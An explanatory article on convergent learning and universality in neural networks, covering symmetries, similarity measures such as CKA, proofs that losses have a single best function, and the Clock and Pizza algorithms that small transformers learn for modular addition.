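# Do separately trained neural networks converge on the same solution when the task is well defined?

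## What would it mean for two training runs to find the same solution?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. A computer starts these numbers at random values and corrects them step by step against examples. If it starts again from different random values, it ends with different numbers. Whether the two networks still solve the problem in the same way is an open question in machine learning, which researchers discuss under the names convergent learning and universality. The answer depends largely on what counts as the same, because two networks can give identical answers and have little in common internally.

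### Networks, losses and seeds

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule, called ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. An engineer chooses this arrangement, called the architecture, before training begins.

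*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is all the weights together, ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the step size.

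A training run takes a network from its starting weights to its final ones. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. A run with a new seed starts from different weights, and nothing guarantees that it reaches the same minimum of the loss. The loss may have several minimisers, which are settings of the weights at which it is lowest. It may also have local minima, where it is lower than at nearby settings but not the lowest overall. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) also points out that practitioners often stop training before it reaches a minimum of any kind.

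### Four levels of sameness

A network with two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of its input, a single number x. In this "mirror" network, one neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output adds their activities. An input of 3 produces activities of 3 and 0, and an input of −3 produces 0 and 3, so the output is 3 in both cases.

A second network, the "offset" network, also has two ReLU neurons, but they receive x and x + 10. To compute its output, the network doubles the first activity, subtracts the second and adds 10. For −3, the activities are 0 and 7, so the output is 0 − 7 + 10 = 3. For 3, they are 3 and 13, so the output is 6 − 13 + 10 = 3.

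The mirror network and the offset network can be compared at four levels. At the coarsest level, the input-output function, they agree, because they return the same answer for every input from −10 upwards. Their algorithms differ. The mirror network splits the number line in half and flips one side, whereas the offset network doubles the positive part of x and then subtracts x. Their representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input, also differ. For the input −3, the mirror network's pattern is 0 and 3, and the offset network's is 0 and 7. Their weights, the most literal level, are different too.

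Two networks with the same architecture and the same weights match at every other level too, but a match at a higher level does not guarantee a match at the levels above it. If the mirror network's output subtracted its second activity from its first instead of adding them, the network would compute a different function, returning x instead of its absolute value. Its internal representation would be the same, because both neurons would respond to every input as before. In the original network, multiplying the weight going into the first neuron by five and dividing the weight coming out of it by five changes neither the recipe for the absolute value nor any output, but it places positive inputs five times as far apart inside the network. Whether that counts as a new representation depends on how much stretching one is willing to ignore, and researchers have disagreed about this.

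### Symmetries

Two networks can also have different weights just because their neurons are in a different order. In the mirror network, the two incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1. Anyone who compared the two lists of weights would conclude that the networks differ, but they compute the same output for every input by the same steps. The only other difference is the order in which the neurons' activities are listed.

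A change like this, which alters the weights or internal coordinates but not the outputs, is called a symmetry. A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained image classifiers whose first layer had 96 units (small pattern detectors that act as neurons), so that layer alone has about 10^150 interchangeable versions. Two runs are extremely unlikely to land on the same one. The serious claim about convergence at this level is therefore that the weights match once someone has put the neurons into corresponding order, not that the raw weights match.

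Reordering neurons is the simplest symmetry, but there are larger ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that one can stretch or shear a layer's activity by any invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the next layer's weights, and leave the next layer's output unchanged. How far a real network allows this depends on the part of the network. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each layer reads from and adds to a shared running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that no operation on this total singles out particular axes, so one can rotate its coordinates and preserve the computation. In a layer of ReLU neurons, an arbitrary rotation would change the computation because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

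Separately trained networks seem to differ partly by a change of coordinates. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018), the internal representations of separately trained, simple convolutional image networks lined up well after a rotation or reflection. Those of ResNet18, a deeper design, lined up less well.

### What "well-posed" means

The offset network agrees with the mirror network only for inputs of −10 or above. Given −25, the mirror network returns 25 and the offset network returns 10. If all the training examples lay between −10 and 10, both networks would have a perfect loss, and further training on those examples would not separate them. When many solutions do equally well in training but differ on other inputs, the problem is called underspecification.

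Here, a well-posed task is one whose training objective has a single best input-output function on the inputs that matter. Mathematicians usually require more, including that small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. Computing the absolute value of a number is well-posed with training data from −10 to 10 if only inputs in that range matter. If −25 also matters, the same training data leaves the task ill-posed.

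The definition of a well-posed task constrains only the function a network computes, not its algorithm or weights. Both toy networks solve the well-posed version perfectly, but they use different algorithms, and swapping the neurons in either one gives a network that computes the same function with its weights rearranged. Well-posedness therefore most easily supports the claim that networks converge in their outputs. Arguing that they also converge in their algorithms or weights requires an extra premise.

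### Measuring each level

Outputs are the easiest to compare because they mean the same thing in both networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the available measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines disagreement as the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different top answers. Equal accuracy is a much weaker form of similarity than low disagreement. Two of the networks that Li and colleagues trained scored 58.65% and 58.84% on the same test images. By the survey's bounds, networks with those scores could disagree on anywhere from 0.19% to 82.51% of the images.

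Disagreement also doesn't measure differences in confidence. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, both answer "cat". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does measure this difference. It is the average, over all possible answers, of the logarithm of the first network's probability divided by the second's, weighted by the first network's probabilities. It is zero when the predictions are identical and about 0.23 in this example, using natural logarithms.

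Representations need more care, since neuron 7 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another. Kornblith and colleagues got round the problem by comparing how each network relates its inputs to one another. Their measure, centered kernel alignment or CKA, starts by running the same inputs through both networks and subtracting each neuron's average activity. For each network it then fills in a square table with the similarity (the dot product) between every pair of inputs. Finally it treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If X and Y hold the centred activities, with a row for each input, the linear version is

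CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly has no effect on the score, while stretching it in one direction does. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

CKA deliberately treats stretching as a difference, even though the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to any two representations whose activities are linearly independent across the test inputs. This can happen whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, so such a measure could fail to tell wide layers apart. CKA avoids this problem, but a high score still does not establish that two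 networks use the same algorithm. The mirror and offset networks, for example, score 0.955 on the inputs −2, 0 and 2. Three inputs are far too few for a serious comparison, but larger comparisons can also mislead.

Counting shared nearest neighbours is a more local test. For each input, the experimenter finds the closest inputs (ten, for example) inside each network, then divides the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. If the two lists share six of fourteen distinct neighbours, that input scores 0.43. The overall score is the average across all inputs. Model stitching is cruder but in some ways more informative. The experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, usually through a small trained connecting layer, and measures how well the hybrid performs. If it does nearly as well as the originals, the late layers can use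 the output of the other network's early layers.

None of these scores shows what steps a network carries out. To find out, researchers propose an algorithm, say which parts of the network implement it, and then delete or alter parts to see whether performance changes as predicted. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested their account of a small network this way in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Deleting the components that their algorithm relied on destroyed performance, while deleting what they took to be noise did not raise the loss and often lowered it. The method is laborious, and researchers must first guess the algorithm.

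Comparing the weights of two networks starts with matching their neurons. Li and colleagues ran two networks on the same images, computed the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the same layer of the other, and looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. After matching, one can measure the distance between the two lists of weights, or look for a loss barrier by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and recording how far the loss rises on the way. The mirror network shows why the matching has to come first. Halfway between it and its swapped twin, both incoming weights are zero and the network returns 0 for every input, even though both endpoints are perfect solutions. When the neurons are matched, the two solutions coincide and there is no barrier.

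### From convergent learning to "the dataset"

Li and colleagues asked nearly the same question in 2015. They trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random starting weights. Some units had almost perfect counterparts in another network, but others had no close match. Even when several units could share a partner, the correlation between a first-layer unit and its best match ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. One explanation they offered was that two networks may use different numbers of units to cover the same family of patterns. For example, if one network had six units for human faces and the other had five, one unit would have no partner.

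Five years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The last, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle, to which a neuron or a combination of neurons responds. A circuit is a set of features, or other components, and the connections through which they carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors in four image networks, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They also pointed out that correlated responses don't prove that two features are the same, since a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body will respond to many of the same photographs. They wanted to see the same connections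 between the same features in many models, and they called the evidence they had "anecdotal".

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that the models share a single family of algorithms, which each model implements with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks that learned the multiplication tables of mathematical groups supported the weak form. Barez and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, with weak universality as agreement in algorithms and strong universality as agreement in representations. They judge that the weak form has better support.

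The boldest modern version of the claim came from outside this literature, in James Betker's short blog post *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (10 June 2023). After almost a year of training image and other generative models at OpenAI, Betker reported that nearly every model with enough weights, trained for long enough on the same dataset, "converges to the same point". He wrote that image generators of quite different designs end up producing the same images. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture, optimiser and other settings affect only how efficiently the model approaches its dataset.

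Betker goes further than Olah and colleagues by treating architecture as irrelevant. His "same point" must refer to outputs, because he makes no claim about circuits and networks of different designs do not have corresponding weights to compare. The post rests on personal observation and contains no measurements, such as pairs of images, similarity scores, or a count of runs. It also leaves "enough" undefined, which makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always call a model that behaves differently too small or too briefly trained. Still, Betker had watched a great many training runs, and others can test what he described.

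The answer affects how researchers should study networks. Working out a network's algorithm can occupy a team for months, and new models arrive faster than that. If runs converge on the same circuits, an explanation of one model carries over to others, and Olah and colleagues imagined cataloguing features in a kind of "periodic table". If they do not, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and, as the essay put it, "hope they stop changing every year". Chughtai and colleagues concluded that, without universality, it makes more sense to build automated tools that can interpret large models directly than to study small networks. Agreement in outputs alone would not be enough, because a test of one model's behaviour might predict another's even if an explanation of how the first works did not apply to the second.

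## Why would a well-defined problem lead every run to the same place?

The argument for convergence starts from the loss. If a training objective has only one best answer, and training is a search for that answer, then every search that succeeds should end in the same place. In full, the argument goes:

1. The standard losses have a single best input-output function.
2. A large enough network, trained for long enough, gets close to that function.
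3. Networks that compute the same function have much the same internals.

The claim about losses has a short proof. The claim about training is roughly true of many networks but hard to guarantee for any of them. The claim about internals is false as stated, though researchers have found conditions under which parts of it hold.

### One best function

Suppose a network has to predict a number y from an input x, and the same x can come with different values of y. Two houses with the same description, for instance, can sell for different prices. Write m(x) for the conditional mean, which is the average of y over all cases with input x. If the network's output is f(x), its average squared error at that input splits into two parts:

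E[(y − f(x))² | x] = E[(y − m(x))² | x] + (f(x) − m(x))².

The cross term drops out because y − m(x) averages zero. The first term on the right is the scatter of y around m(x), which no choice of f can change. The second is zero when f(x) = m(x) and positive otherwise, so the conditional mean is the only minimiser. If houses of a certain description sell for 200,000 or 300,000 equally often, the best prediction is 250,000, even though none sells for that.

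Classifiers and language models predict probabilities instead, and their usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. At a given input, let p(y) be the true probability of each answer and q(y) the network's. The average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which doesn't depend on the network. The second is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the network's. It can't be negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p and averaging over p gives Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p = 0. Cross-entropy therefore exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence, and only the true probabilities reach the minimum. If it rains on 70% of days like today, a forecast of 70% has an average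 loss of 0.611 and a forecast of 50% has 0.693, so the KL divergence for the 50% forecast is 0.082.

Whether a task is well defined depends on the loss as well as the data, because some losses allow more than one best prediction. If y is 0 or 10 equally often, every prediction between 0 and 10 has the same average absolute error, 5. Counting wrong answers constrains the network even less, since it determines only which answer should be ranked first, not the probabilities themselves.

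The proofs also concern averages over all the cases that could arise, whereas a training set is finite. If every photograph in it appears once, with one label, the best function on the training set gives each photograph's label a probability of 1. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities and never produces exactly 0 or 1. Larger weights can bring such a network closer to the best function, but no finite weights reach it.

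### How close is close enough?

The squared-error formula also guarantees that two runs' outputs must become similar as both losses approach the lowest possible value. If each run comes within 0.01 of that value, each function differs from the conditional mean by at most 0.01 in mean square. By the triangle inequality, the two functions then differ from each other by at most 0.04 in mean square.

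That guarantee covers only the average error, weighted by how often each input occurs. If an input turns up once in 10,000 cases, a prediction that is wrong by 10 can add only 0.01 to the loss. Two runs with very low loss can therefore make very different predictions for such an input.

Whether runs get this close depends partly on the size of the network. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "capacity hypothesis" that bigger models are more likely to converge on a shared representation. A small network may be unable to express the best solution, so two small networks may settle on different approximations to it. A larger network can express more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. This argument is persuasive for outputs, where the proofs above establish a single target, but for representations it assumes that a single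 best one exists.

### Two weights and a product of six

The smallest network with an internal layer has one hidden unit, with no bias and no ReLU. It multiplies x by a weight a, then multiplies the result by a weight b, so its output is abx. If the task is to fit y = 6x, the fit is perfect whenever ab = 6. The pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all work, as does every other point on the two branches of the curve ab = 6, so infinitely many networks compute the one best function.

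The starting weights determine which solution a run finds. Gradient descent changes weight a in proportion to b and weight b in proportion to a, so with very small steps a² − b² stays almost constant. A run that starts at (3, 1) ends near (3.35, 1.79), while a run that starts at (1, 3) ends near (1.79, 3.35). A run that starts at (0, 0) doesn't move because both slopes are zero, so the network keeps returning 0 for every input.

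Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Among the exact fits,

a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (a − b)² + 12,

which is lowest when a = b. The pair (1, 6) has a total of 37 and (2, 3) has 13, but (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6) have only 12. The preference for small weights has reduced a whole curve to two points. In practice, weight decay also pulls the product slightly below 6, so a run reaches these points exactly only in the limit of very weak decay.

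With several hidden units, a and b become lists of input and output weights, u and v, and the fit is exact when their dot product is 6. The same algebra gives |u|² + |v|² = |u − v|² + 12, so the smallest-norm fits have u = v with a squared length of 6. For two hidden units, these fits form a circle. One run might end at u = v = (√6, 0), where one neuron produces the entire output, and another at u = v = (√3, √3), where both contribute equally. Rotating u and v together changes neither the output nor the norm, so neither the task nor weight decay favours one angle over another.

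Even so, the dot product between the activity patterns for any two inputs is the same in all these networks. Inputs x and x′ produce the patterns xu and x′u, whose dot product is 6xx′ wherever u lies on the circle. CKA depends only on these dot products (after centring), so it gives any two of these networks a score of 1.

That agreement can fail when the input contains something irrelevant. Suppose the inputs are x₁ and x₂, and the target is 6x₁. One network has a single active hidden unit, which computes √6·x₁. A second network has the same unit plus another that computes 10x₂ and has an outgoing weight of zero. The two networks give the same output for every input, but if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the networks' CKA score is about 0.06.

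In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representation. They also found that networks that tolerate noise in their weights must use representations specific to the task. The cluttered network illustrates a possible reason. An error of 0.1 in its unused outgoing weight would add x₂ to its output, but the same error would not change the lean network's output, because that network has no activity there.

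Preferences for small weights and for tolerance of noise are inductive biases, which favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In these examples, the networks converge internally because of the bias as much as the task.

### When equal outputs fix a representation

One result about the last hidden layer does not depend on a preference for small weights. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) consider networks that turn an input x into a list of M numbers, the embedding f(x), and assign each possible answer y a list of M numbers, g(y). The answer's score is the dot product of the two lists, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Many classifiers and most language models have this form.

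Suppose two such networks give exactly the same probabilities. For any two answers, call them r and s, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(r) − g(s))·f(x), because the softmax's common denominator cancels. The other network must give the same value, so

(g′(r) − g′(s))·f′(x) = (g(r) − g(s))·f(x).

Each pair of answers gives one linear equation connecting the two embeddings. With M pairs whose differences are linearly independent, solving these equations shows that the embeddings are the same up to a linear map, f′(x) = Tf(x), where T is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

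The theorem requires the two networks' probabilities to be exactly equal, which Roeder and colleagues expect only in the limit of unlimited data and complete training. Both networks must also have embeddings of the same length M, and there must be at least M + 1 possible answers with sufficiently varied lists, which they call the diversity condition. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has enough possible answers because it chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its embeddings are far shorter than that. An image classifier with ten classes and a last layer of 512 units fails the condition. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the last hidden layer. T can also stretch as well as rotate, so two networks that satisfy the theorem can still have a CKA score below 1.

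Roeder and colleagues tested the result with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best. The score is 1 when each representation is a linear map of the other. On an artificial task with 18 classes, the score for two runs reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, similarity rose during training and was higher with more data and wider networks (64 to 8,192 hidden units). Four sizes of GPT-2 were much more similar in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This fits the theory, but the four models have embeddings of different lengths, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

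Real runs never produce exactly the same probabilities, and a near match does not guarantee similar embeddings. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two networks of this kind can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to turning one embedding into the other. With M = 2, their construction can be pictured as arrows of equal length drawn from the centre of a page. Each arrow is a label, and the images with that label sit close to its direction. A second network has the same arrows in a different order, so each label has new neighbours, and its images have moved with it. When the arrows are long, both networks give nearly all the probability to the same label for each image, and the order of the arrows affects only how they divide the small remainder among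 the other labels.

In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the arrows from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two embeddings never rose above 0.001. They also showed that if every distinct training input has only one label, as in most collections of labelled photographs, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy and still have incompatible embeddings. When several answers have substantial probability, the true distribution determines more of the ratios the linear-map theorem relies on. Text provides some such cases, but Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

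These proofs show that such pairs exist, but training might never produce them. To see what happens in practice, the group trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, their outputs were also far apart, with a KL divergence of about 1.13, so the experiment is weak evidence that nearly equal functions have different representations. With only two dimensions for ten classes, each class also has few neighbours, so their order matters more than it might in an ordinary classifier.

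Nielsen and colleagues found a measure of closeness between networks that limits how much their representations can differ. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities the networks assign to answers, so unlikely answers count too. If two networks are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding dimension. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for 2-dimensional embeddings and about 0.00065 for 768-dimensional ones. None of their CIFAR-10 models were close enough for the bound to be informative. On artificial tasks with twenty random seeds, wider networks were closer on this measure and had more similar representations, as the capacity hypothesis predicts.

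### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

A separate argument, from neuroscience, is that convergence should increase with difficulty. Networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories turned out to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, although their training used no recordings from brains. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain this with the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller and less varied the set of solutions, and the more likely any two good solutions are to resemble each other. They picture a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and height is performance. If the landscape has one peak, any network that performs well must have the features found there, but if it has many distant peaks, a solution's features depend mostly on accidents of its history.

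Huh and colleagues make a similar argument about the number of tasks. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general training narrows the range of possible representations. For example, if the task also required the output 6x₂, the lean network would fail because it discards x₂, and the cluttered network would have to use its second unit.

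Part of this follows from logic alone, since every network that can do two tasks can do the first, so adding a task never enlarges the set of solutions. But a smaller set isn't necessarily more uniform, because removing 98 of 100 solutions might leave the two that differ most. Comparing the sets also assumes a fixed architecture, and engineers usually give harder tasks to bigger networks, which have more ways of solving them. Huh and colleagues limit the argument to systems trained to do well on many tasks, because a special-purpose system might do better with a shortcut.

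Huh and colleagues answer the worry about size with a third argument, the simplicity bias hypothesis. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, partly because of weight decay and similar techniques, but also without them. The researchers propose that this tendency grows stronger with size. If so, a bigger network has more solutions available but picks from a narrower range of them. How narrow that range is depends on what "simple" means. If it means the smallest norm, the y = 6x example has two solutions with one hidden unit and a full circle of solutions with two hidden units.

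Huh and colleagues also work through an idealised case in which the representation has a unique form. The world consists of separate events, and each kind of observation records every event without loss. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of two representations equals the logarithm of how many times more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant. Once the activity is centred, the representations of two networks at this optimum can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is much less freedom than an arbitrary linear map allows. The assumption of lossless observation is unrealistic, since real photographs and sentences both omit information.

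Contravariance was an informal idea until Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized it in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units a layer can use to reach a given loss. A ReLU unit counts as used if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer depends on its output. By this definition, the offset network described earlier has an unused unit, because x + 10 never changes sign for inputs between −10 and 10.

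Each used unit puts a bend in the network's response that an invertible linear map can't remove, so the units can't be rotated freely as they could in the y = 6x example, where all of them were linear. Suppose two networks match up to a linear map (plus a constant shift) in the inputs to one layer's units and again in the inputs to the next layer's. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the used units in the earlier layer must then match one for one, apart from a change of scale. If the task requires 300 of a layer's 512 units, at least those 300, or about 59%, match in this way. They also prove that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, agreement at the final layer implies agreement at the layers before it, except for a set of weights that has zero probability of being chosen at random.

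This is the strongest support so far for the claim that a network's function determines its internals, but it depends on two assumptions that Yamins and Nayebi leave open. One is that trained networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi expect real networks to use a moderate or high share of the units in each layer, but they haven't measured it. The other is that training doesn't lead networks towards the exceptional weights. It might, because gradient descent is very far from choosing weights at random. In the version of the theorem for approximate agreement, the mismatch is also multiplied by an unknown constant at every layer it passes through. If each constant were 2, ten layers would magnify a small mismatch about a thousandfold.

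Even strong contravariance does not guarantee that networks will have similar weights. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar across random seeds but their weights more different.

### Unseen inputs, unfinished training and ties

None of these arguments covers inputs that never occur in training. The proofs of uniqueness treat each input separately, so a perfect fit at x = 1 and x = 2 does not determine the output at x = 3. A purely linear network that fits y = 6x at those two points must return 18 at x = 3, because two points determine a line. A network with ReLU units is less constrained, as the offset network's output at −25 showed. Any agreement between runs at x = 3 must come from their shared inductive bias.

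Unfinished training can be hard to notice because a network's outputs can settle long before its weights do. With weight decay, the imbalance a² − b² in the two-weight network shrinks, and every run that doesn't get stuck at zero eventually approaches one of the two balanced solutions. But if the inputs have an average square of 1 and the decay strength is 0.001, the error in the output halves several thousand times faster than the imbalance does. If training stops when the loss looks flat, the network will compute a nearly perfect function, but its weights will still reflect where the run started. Cao and Yamins accept that practical learning rules can stop short or get stuck, and hope only that a model fails in the same ways as the brain.

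Finally, several solutions can be equally simple. The ties in the y = 6x example are harmless, since the solutions differ only by a change of sign or a rotation of the hidden units. But a task can have symmetries of its own. On a clock face, 3 + 10 = 1. If you multiply every hour by 5, going round the clock as needed, 3 stays at 3, 10 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 5. The new sum, 3 + 2 = 5, is also correct, and the same is true for every other sum. So for any network that adds hours, there is a second network that treats each hour as the first treats five times that hour. Its weights are equally large and its answers equally correct. The complete table of sums gives no reason to prefer either network, so which one training produces depends on the random seed.

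## Do networks trained on modular addition all learn the same algorithm?

Modular addition is clock arithmetic with any number of hours. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and n − 1, and has to output (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing their sum by n. If n = 7, the answer for 3 and 5 is 1, because dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The task is very well defined, since there are only n² possible inputs and each has exactly one right answer. It is also small enough for researchers to work out most of what a trained network does. They agree that the networks represent the numbers as waves, but they have disagreed about whether all the networks use those waves in the same way.

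### Adding angles on a circle

The usual solution begins by spacing the numbers 0 to n − 1 evenly round a circle, with each number a at the angle 2πfa/n. The frequency f is the number of times the sequence goes round the circle. With n = 7, consecutive numbers are 51.4° apart at frequency 1 and 102.9° apart at frequency 2. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, so only three are distinct. For any odd n, there are (n − 1)/2 distinct frequencies.

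The network then adds the angles. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 sits at 257.1°. Together they make 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. Since the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it needs products to do this:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c by its closeness to the total angle, and adds the scores from all its frequencies:

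score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n).

The right answer gets 1 from every frequency, the most a cosine can give. For 3 + 5 with n = 7, the scores are:

| Frequencies | c = 1 (correct) | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.377 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.401 | −1.123 | −0.277 | 1.599 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.277 | 0.401 | −1.123 | 1.599 |
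| 2 and 3 | 2 | −1.123 | −0.277 | 0.401 | 1.599 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

One frequency is enough to get the answer right, but the correct answer scores only 0.377 higher than the runner-up. Adding a second frequency widens this margin because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on the other. The three possible pairs of frequencies have different runners-up but the same smallest margin, so nothing in the task favours one pair over another.

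The tie comes from the relabelling symmetry of the clock face. When n = 7, relabelling every number as its double turns frequencies 1 and 2 into 2 and 4, and 4 is equivalent to 3. Doubling again gives 3 and 1. There are more ties as n grows. With n = 59, a common choice in this research, there are 29 frequencies and 23,751 ways to choose four of them. Relabelling sorts these into 819 families of 29 sets each, and all the sets in a family work equally well.

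### Clock and Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get other examples right. They concluded that the network placed numbers on circles and added the angles. They attributed the multiplication this requires to attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information from different positions in the input, in proportions it computes from the input itself.

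Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and reported a second one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had fixed attention weights, so its attention could add the two numbers' positions but not multiply them.

The Pizza algorithm, proposed for Model A, uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. At frequency 1 with n = 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is inside the circle at 205.7°. Other pairs with the same sum modulo 7 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is on the rim in the same direction, and the midpoint of 0 and 1 is on the opposite side of the centre. Each possible answer therefore has its own line, and the network has to identify which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the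 midpoint.

Doubling the midpoint's angle removes the difference between opposite slices. Twice 205.7° is 411.4°, the Clock's total. The network can double an angle t approximately without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as the mirror network did. Each frequency then contributes

|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n).

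The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the network less certain about numbers that are far apart on the circle. For 3 and 5, this distance is 0.623 at frequency 1, which cuts the margin from 0.377 to 0.235. It is 0.223 at frequency 2 and 0.901 at frequency 3. Two numbers opposite each other have their midpoint at the centre, where the slices meet and the frequency gives no information, so a Pizza network needs other frequencies to add them.

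Zhong and colleagues tested for the two algorithms in several ways. Averaging treats a and b alike, so in a Pizza network a small change to either number's embedding should affect the scores in the same way. This "gradient symmetricity" was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. They also measured "distance irrelevance", which is low when the right answer's score depends heavily on the distance between a and b. It was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B. When they reduced Model A's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Model B needed only three to get every sum right.

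They then trained many transformers with attention between fixed and ordinary. Those closer to fixed attention mostly looked like Pizzas, and those closer to ordinary attention mostly looked like Clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved towards ordinary attention as the networks got wider. Some networks near it may use both algorithms, each on different circles. Because every run had its own attention setting, these experiments show more about the effect of architecture than about the effect of changing only the seed.

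The comparison also left out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues counted the embeddings as circular in only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and in between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other embeddings formed lines or tangled three-dimensional curves, which the group left for later study.

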